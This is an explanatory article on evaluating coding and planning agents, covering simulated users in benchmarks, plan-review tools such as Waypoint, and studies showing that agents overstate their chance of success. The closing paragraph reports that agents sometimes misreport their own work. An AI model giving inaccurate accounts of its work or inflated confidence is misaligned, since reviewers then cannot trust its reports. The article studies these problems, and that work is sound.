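Replacing the model that plays the user can even change which agent ranks first. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a test of long coding sessions, GPT 5.5 solved 25.3% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user. When GPT 5.5 played the user, Opus 4.8 solved 30.7% and GPT 5.5 solved 24.0%. The percentages suggest the test had about 75 tasks, so the change for Opus 4.8 was only about six tasks.

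Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of simulated users and people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people take the simulated user's place in 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. A simulated customer often opens with a full name, an email address and an order number, whereas a person may just say they need help with a return. Simulators were also more polite and complained less when the agent made mistakes.

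More capable models weren't reliably more realistic as simulated users. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one simulator to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits moved closer to those of the participants, but its overall resemblance to them got worse. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between 24 simulators and real users in coding and writing tasks, so the problem isn't limited to customer service.

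Even Zhou's participants were acting, with their private information on a task sheet, so they didn't have to remember it or realise that it mattered. *Collaborative Gym* (2024) used simulated users in one condition, but in another it recruited real people who needed to plan a trip, analyse data or write up related research. They worked with an agent powered by GPT-4o and rated the results. These users had their own preferences, which is more realistic, but it left the researchers without a list of hidden facts to check the agent against. They can't tell from a low rating whether the agent missed something the user knew or just did poor work.

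### Two partners with half a plan each

In most of these tests, only the agent lacks information. In *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue*, Bara, Ma and colleagues (2023) studied pairs in which both partners lacked information. Two players in a three-dimensional block world had to make a particular material by creating blocks and combining them in the right order. Each player's diagram showed all the sub-goals but only some of the links between them, and neither player could finish alone, but they could talk by text chat.

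Bara and colleagues trained neural networks on these sessions to predict, from one player's position, which links that player was missing and which the partner was missing. The networks were better at predicting the partner's missing links than the player's own. They also gave better and more stable results when they first learned to predict what the partner was trying to do, what the partner knew, and the purpose of each message.

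The difference could arise without any insight into the partner's mind, because the network only has to choose the partner's missing links from the links it already has, while its own could be any of the other possible links. With eight sub-goals there are 56 possible links from one to another, so a player who knows five of them has 51 candidates for their own missing links but only five for the partner's.

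Bara and colleagues conclude that each partner should point out what the other seems to be missing and prompt the other to do the same. The human outside the damaged building is well placed to do this because she already knows about the rubble and only has to judge whether the robot does. The robot would have to think of everything that might have changed since the fire. But the block-world players always had a complete and correct plan between them, so the study doesn't cover a partner that has false information.

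### Reviewing an agent's plan

Several software agents now let people see a plan before the work starts. *Magentic-UI* (2025), an open-source research prototype from Microsoft for web-browsing agents, lets the user and the agent work out a plan together, and its "action guards" later ask the user to approve risky actions. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan in a document that a scientist and an agent share. They can divide the steps between them, so the scientist can take a step that depends on something only the scientist knows.

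Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have planning modes. The agent reads the code without changing it, may ask questions, and then writes a plan that lists the files it will change and describes the changes. The programmer can approve the plan or ask for revisions. As *Waypoint* points out, a list of steps doesn't show which ones are based on guesses.

An agent's questions before planning may bring out more of a person's requirements than the plan does. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, had 24 people make spreadsheets such as a household budget, once with a planning mode and once without. The planning agent asked questions first, and if someone skipped one, it made an assumption and stated it in the plan. Of the new requirements that people gave in planning mode, 37% came in reply to the agent's questions and only 7% after seeing the plan. Ten of the 24 people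 changed the first plan. However, the questions came first, so there were fewer requirements left for the plan to bring out.

People mentioned about as many requirements without the planning mode as with it, but without it they raised more of them after seeing the spreadsheet. The finished spreadsheets were also similar. Seeing the agent's work is a good way to discover a missing requirement when the work is a draft budget, but a bad way when the agent is deleting files.

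*Waypoint* tested a plan format that makes the agent's assumptions visible. The agent states which code and documents it looked at and which it couldn't reach. It labels each important assumption as found in the code, stated by a named source, to be tested later, or merely asserted. It then rereads the finished plan for assumptions it used but didn't state. Sixteen developers each planned one new feature this way and another with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex.

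| | Ordinary planning mode | *Waypoint* |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent on review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Accepted requests that the agent then carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

With *Waypoint*, developers felt better able to judge the plan's assumptions and more willing to let the agent go ahead, but they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. They corrected the software's behaviour at the same rate in both conditions, about once every 19 minutes of review. The new format may have worked mainly by keeping people reviewing for longer, although the review time includes time the agent spent on revisions.

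Neither study shows how many errors people catch before an agent acts, because the researchers didn't plant any. All 32 plans in the *Waypoint* study led to software that passed every test of the requested features, and so did 16 attempts without a plan. The tests were not very demanding, since one program passed them all even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile parts. The experiments by He and colleagues and by Schneider and colleagues did include errors, and people missed many of them, so those experiments remain better evidence of how many errors people catch.

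### Whether an agent can say what it doesn't know

If agents could report their uncertainty accurately, a reviewer could concentrate on the uncertain parts of a plan. For this to work, an agent's average confidence needs to match its success rate, and its confidence needs to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong.

Agents often overestimate their chance of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated this chance after finishing a task. In the worst case, a Gemini model estimated 77% on average but succeeded 22% of the time. If an agent should stop to ask whenever its chance of failure is above 30%, this one would put that chance at 23% and carry on, even though it fails 78% of the time.

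Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found that every model they tested was overconfident, and that several became more so as they worked through a long task. The models made roughly sensible decisions about which tasks to attempt, given their own estimates of whether they would succeed, but those estimates were too high.

Most of those models could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance, so their confidence is somewhat useful to a reviewer, who could start with the tasks where it is lowest. But this ability seems to depend on the task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to pick out the answer written by a teenager. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when they were wrong. Some models were also consistently more confident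 than others, so a rating of "90% sure" was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives a better picture of the best models. It scores each answer by the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An agent that always said 77% and was right 22% of the time would score 0.47, while one that always said 50% would score 0.25. Two of the 15 models beat the human tester on 200 multiple-choice questions. The model with the most right answers did not have the most accurate confidence, and several models did worse than a baseline that guessed at random with suitably low confidence.

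Even an accurate confidence score can't reveal a gap in an agent's knowledge that the agent hasn't recognised. An agent in *AM-Bench* could have been rightly confident of finishing its task while breaking a rule it didn't know about.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, agents asked to judge their work tended to be most accurate when the instructions told them to look for bugs in it, though they remained overconfident. The equivalent for a plan would be to have the agent look for reasons the plan might fail before starting it.

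A reviewer can also ask the agent for the source of an assumption, which is easier to check than a percentage. If the agent cites a particular file, she can open it and look. This is worth doing because Tang and colleagues found that agents sometimes misreport their own work, though it won't reveal an assumption the agent failed to list.
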